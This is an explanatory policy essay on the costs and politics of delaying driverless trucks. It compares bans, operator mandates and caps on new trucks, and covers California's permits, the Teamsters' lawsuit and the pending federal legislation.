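The simplest way to slow driverless trucks is to ban them. A human-operator mandate allows self-driving trucks but requires a qualified person on board. Phased permits require developers to test with a person behind the wheel, and then without one, before they can haul freight with an empty cab.

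At current prices, requiring a driver in the cab would work much like a ban on driverless trucks. A driver costs a carrier $1.03 a mile, and adding Aurora's subscription at 85 cents a mile would bring the total to $1.88. Few carriers would pay for both, so most would keep ordinary trucks. Carriers would adopt the system only if it cost less than it saved them through lower fuel bills or fewer crashes.

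### What it costs to keep a job

Suppose a mandate preserves the job of one driver who covers 100,000 miles a year. The carrier and its customers forgo savings of 18 cents a mile, or $18,000 a year, and Aurora loses a sale. If competition between developers later cut the subscription to 30 cents a mile, preserving the job would cost $73,000 a year. That is almost as much each year as the total a typical displaced worker loses over 20 years, about $80,000. The mandate would also cover drivers who were about to retire or could easily have found work at similar pay.

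Postponing the whole rollout is expensive too. On the federal model's fast path, the yearly gain from driverless trucks grows to roughly $41 billion in the thirtieth year. A one-year delay would lose the country that last and largest gain, worth about $120 per resident, or around half that after discounting at 5% a year. The same path has five years of layoffs, with at most 11,000 people laid off in each. Even if each person lost $120,000, the losses would total at most $6.6 billion.

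That comparison leaves out the people whom delay helps most easily, including three whom most compensation schemes would miss. The owner-operator whose income would drop from $60,000 to $40,000 keeps earning $60,000 for as long as human drivers face no cheaper competitor. The driver who would have quit after losing miles keeps her miles, and the truck-stop cook keeps her customers.

Delaying driverless trucks leads to few additional deaths while the fleet is small. Aurora's planned 200 trucks would cover about 40 million miles a year, and large-truck crashes kill roughly one person over that distance. Even perfect driverless trucks would therefore prevent about one death a year, whereas Steer expects a fleet of 170,000 to prevent hundreds.

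But a ban also stops the driving that would show whether the trucks are safe. A fleet would have to drive about 120 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse than the human average. Six hundred trucks could drive that far in a year. California can wait for results from Texas, but at least one state has to allow the trucks for there to be any results.

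### Stopping the trucks or limiting their number

A temporary ban may postpone layoffs without preventing any. In the earlier example of 400,000 long-haul drivers, about 42,000 leave each year, and carriers would keep replacing them during a five-year ban. If carriers then cut 60,000 jobs in the first year after the ban, they would still lay off about 18,000 drivers, because only about 42,000 would leave anyway.

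The ban changes who is at risk. About 43% of today's drivers would have left by the time it ended, many of them to retire, and newer drivers would have replaced them. Carriers would have spent five years training some 210,000 people for work that was about to disappear. Layoffs could even be worse than without a ban if developers used those years to cut their prices and prepare to build more trucks.

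A limit on the number of new driverless trucks does more for drivers at a lower cost. If the government let the trucks replace only 42,000 drivers in the first year, all the job cuts could be covered by drivers who leave on their own, and shippers would still get 70% of the savings they would get without the limit. The International Transport Forum has proposed permits that could work this way. However, a national limit would not protect drivers at a Texas terminal if most of the cuts there fell on people with no plans to leave.

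| Rule | Whose income it protects | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | All long-haul drivers, until it ends | Shippers, shoppers and developers |
| Human-operator mandate | All long-haul drivers, though cheap systems could later turn driving into lower-paid monitoring | Shippers, shoppers and developers |
| Phased permits | Drivers on routes that developers are still testing | Mainly developers, who pay for the testing |
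| Yearly limit on new trucks | Most drivers, if job cuts stay below departures | Shippers who want more trucks than the limit allows |

### California opens its roads

Until April 2026, California was the only state that prohibited large self-driving vehicles. Its legislature twice passed bills that would have allowed them only with a trained person on board, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, in 2023 and 2024. In the first veto he argued that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already had the power to regulate the trucks. He also promised that the state's labour agency would recommend ways to limit the harm to drivers.

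The DMV lifted the ban on April 28 (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). In August, the DMV gave the first permits to Aurora and Kodiak. Both must keep a safety driver behind the wheel, and they can't test on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless the truck is taking a direct route. Kodiak's chief executive called the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge), but the company started with a handful of trucks, mostly near its office in Mountain View.

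Under these permits, no driver in California will lose work to a truck with no one in the cab. A 2025 draft of the rules required at least 500,000 test miles for heavy trucks at each stage. Five trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year would take a year to finish one stage.

### The Teamsters' lawsuit

On August 5, days before the DMV issued those permits, the Teamsters sued several state agencies in Alameda County, asking the court to strike down the rules and stop the DMV from enforcing them (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*).

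The legal argument is about procedure. California agencies must publish a detailed economic assessment before they adopt a major regulation, generally one with an economic impact above $50 million in a year. Announcing the suit, Teamsters California (2026) accused the DMV of having "circumvented laws". The union argues that the DMV skipped the assessment and failed to weigh the danger to other road users.

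The union's complaint about the assessment looks plausible. Drivers' pay and benefits come to $1.03 a mile, so about 240 driverless trucks covering 200,000 miles each would replace $50 million of them in a year. Even the R Street Institute, which opposes the suit, accepts that the union may be right on this point. It objects that the union is asking the court to repeal the rules instead of asking for the missing study.

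The union's job figures are much weaker. R Street reports a claim that the rules endanger more than 200,000 drivers' jobs, while Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, puts the union's figure at around 400,000. The higher number is close to estimates of the long-haul jobs at risk nationwide. California has roughly 200,000 heavy-truck drivers of all kinds, and most do local or regional work. If the long-haul share is the same there as nationally, about 36,000 California drivers are exposed. In its suit, the union describes the jobs at risk as union jobs, but the Teamsters represent few truckload drivers.

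The court can decide whether the DMV had to do the assessment without deciding how many jobs are at risk. The case appeared to still be pending in early December. If the union wins, the DMV could do the assessment and then readopt the same rules, so a victory might delay driverless trucks by only a year or two. The next governor could also change the policy after taking office in January.

### Texas and the state line

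Texas has allowed vehicles with no one on board since 2017. Under a 2025 law, companies need the state's authorisation to run them commercially, but they don't need a person in the cab. After Aurora's launch that year, the Teamsters called for Texas to require a human operator too. The Dallas Express quotes Brent Taylor, a union vice president, who wanted to protect the "hundreds of thousands of Texans who turn a key for a living".

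Texas has gained jobs by allowing driverless trucks. Kodiak is based in California but runs its driverless trucks in Texas, where technicians and inspectors look after them. There are far fewer of these jobs than driving jobs the trucks replace, but many of the drivers live in other states.

If California brought back a strict rule on driverless trucks while neighbouring states kept allowing them, the rule would protect drivers' work on only the California part of each interstate trip. A load from Los Angeles to Dallas travels about 1,440 miles, only about 225 of them in California. A local driver could take the trailer to a transfer hub just inside Arizona and be home the same night, and a driverless truck could take it on to Dallas. The long-haul driver who used to make the whole trip would still lose that work. Drivers who work only within California, such as between Los Angeles and Sacramento,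 would get much more protection.

It's hard to tell how much freight would leave California to avoid such a rule, but probably not much. At an extra 18 cents a mile, the Californian part of the Dallas trip would cost about $40 more, or just over 1% of the cost of the whole haul. Companies would be unlikely to move a warehouse to Arizona to save that amount. With a 30-cent subscription, the extra cost would be about $164, or 5%, which could influence where companies build new warehouses, especially if they serve several states.

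### What Congress and the Transportation Department want

Federal policy favours a faster rollout. Guthrie (2026), in *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built*, reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new automated-vehicle strategy in September with the slogan "at the speed of Trump". The strategy includes commercial trucks and aims to move from limited deployments to wider use (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*). But a strategy can't override state law by itself.

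The main bill is the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport package. It would give the Transportation Department two years to write a safety standard for self-driving trucks, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Manufacturers would have to make a documented case that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones, and would certify this themselves.

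The bill would save very few long-haul drivers' jobs, because it requires a person on board only for hazardous loads and for vehicles that mainly carry children. Among freight drivers, tanker drivers would benefit most clearly, but they were already among the least likely to lose their jobs. García (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. García of Illinois*, proposed a temporary mandate for city buses and coaches, which would not have helped truckers either.

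The rules for remote staff may matter more. Remote assistants would need a commercial driving licence and have to work in the United States, which would give former drivers an advantage. A committee that includes labour representatives would advise on how many trucks one person may oversee. A limit of ten moving trucks per assistant would support three times as many of these jobs as a limit of 30.

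The bill offers training grants for displaced workers. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) gives the first year's budget as $27.5 million, with more in later years. The first year's money would pay for about 11,000 short courses at $2,500 each. According to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*, the department would have 12 months to set up the grants, which drivers and mechanics could use to learn to operate and maintain self-driving trucks. The summary in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS BUILD America 250 Section by Section* mentions no wage insurance or income support.

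The bill would also leave states with more power than its supporters suggest. Representative Vince Fong's original proposal, the *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), would have overridden state laws that require a person on board. His office still listed that override among the provisions in *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026). But the committee's summary describes a smaller change, which would bring self-driving trucks under an existing power to set aside state safety rules.

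*The BUILD America 250 Act*, by the law firm Sidley, explains that to override a state rule, federal officials would have to find that it is stricter than the federal one and that it has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. They have rarely used this power. In 2018 they used it against California's rules on drivers' meal and rest breaks, and a court upheld the decision partly because judges then deferred to agencies' readings of the law, which they no longer have to do. A mandate that a state justified as job protection would be easier to strike down than one it could defend on safety grounds. Unions therefore have a reason to emphasize crashes even when their members worry more about work.

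| Bill | What it would do about driverless trucks | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BUILD America 250 Act | Create a federal safety standard and training grants, with limited power over state rules | A House committee passed it 62–2 in May, but the full House hasn't voted |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Allow self-driving cars and trucks if manufacturers make a safety case | In a House committee, with no agreement |
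| AMERICA DRIVES Act | Override state laws that require a person on board | Some parts are in the BUILD America 250 Act |

The House is unlikely to vote on the BUILD America 250 Act before the current Congress ends in January, according to Davis (2026) in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. But Rick Larsen, the Democrat who will probably lead the committee next year, has said he won't start from scratch, a decision Wilson (2026) criticises in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. The truck rules could therefore return in much the same form.

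The Senate had not released a bill by June, but Ted Cruz, chairman of its commerce committee, wanted it to include self-driving vehicles. According to the Miami Herald, early talks focused on cars, but Cruz had heard that the Teamsters wanted trucks included. Gallagher notes in *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* that earlier versions of the SELF DRIVE Act, in 2017 and 2021, left trucks out, probably to avoid a fight with labour. Because driverless trucks are already on the road in Texas, leaving them out of a federal law no longer protects drivers. *Lawmakers want driverless vehicle rules in transportation bill* (2025), posted by Representative Kevin Mullin's office, reported that Republican Senator Josh Hawley wanted to go further and was writing a bill in September 2025 to slow the rollout.

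### What each side stands to gain

The Teamsters' position closely fits their members' interests. A mandate would protect well-paid highway jobs at UPS and the unionised less-than-truckload carriers, and stop non-union competitors from using driverless trucks to undercut those employers. For a truckload driver earning $11 an hour, it would preserve a much worse job, though perhaps the best one available locally.

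The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association objects that the SELF DRIVE Act would let developers vouch for their own trucks without independent verification, according to FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road*. Owner-operators also have a financial interest in delay, since driverless trucks would push down their rates, but the objection is still a good one. Independent tests would slow developers somewhat and, unlike a mandate, could end once the trucks had passed.

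Jonathan Wood, a South Carolina driver for a large fleet, wrote to Congress to ask for a qualified driver in every truck. In Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026), he describes an automatic system that braked hard when nothing was in the way. He also points out that airliners still carry two pilots despite decades of automation. The comparison is limited because an airline spreads its pilots' pay over a planeload of passengers, while a driver accounts for about 44% of the cost of running a truck.

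Wood wants retraining to be only one part of the help that drivers get, because of what happened to his father. His father lost a textile job after the 1990s trade deal with Mexico and Canada, and had to earn a school diploma and learn a new skill while supporting a family. He had a heart attack, which Wood blames on the stress, and never returned to work.

Large and small carriers have different interests in delay. The American Trucking Associations supports national rules for self-driving trucks, which would suit large fleets that cross many states and can afford the technology. A carrier with five trucks, like an owner-operator, gains from delay because it may otherwise lose its customers before it can buy a driverless truck.

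Developers want one set of rules and fewer state restrictions. Fong's office counts 35 states that allow some testing or deployment. AVIA, the developers' trade association, warns that China could take the lead, and cites its members' more than 360 million autonomous miles as evidence that the technology is ready. That total includes robotaxis, and Aurora's 500,000 driverless miles are less than 0.2% of it, so the total is weak evidence about heavy trucks on highways.

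### Delay without a programme

California kept heavy self-driving trucks out for another two and a half years after Newsom's first veto. For most of that time, there were no commercial driverless trucks anywhere in the country, so the ban protected very few jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance stayed closed to new workers throughout, and Congress did not replace it, so a California driver who lost work to automation today would get no more federal help than in 2023.

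Delay is worth more if governments use it to prepare. If Congress set aside $100 million a year during a five-year delay, it could pay 5,000 drivers $100,000 each when the trucks arrived. Meanwhile, the Labor Department could use tax records to work out how long each driver had been in the industry, so that payments could start soon after the first layoffs. Carriers could also warn recruits that long-haul work might not last.

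Without any of this, five more years would help mainly the oldest drivers. A 60-year-old could keep driving until 65 and retire. A 45-year-old would get five more years of pay but then have to look for new work at 50, when employers may be less willing to hire a beginner.
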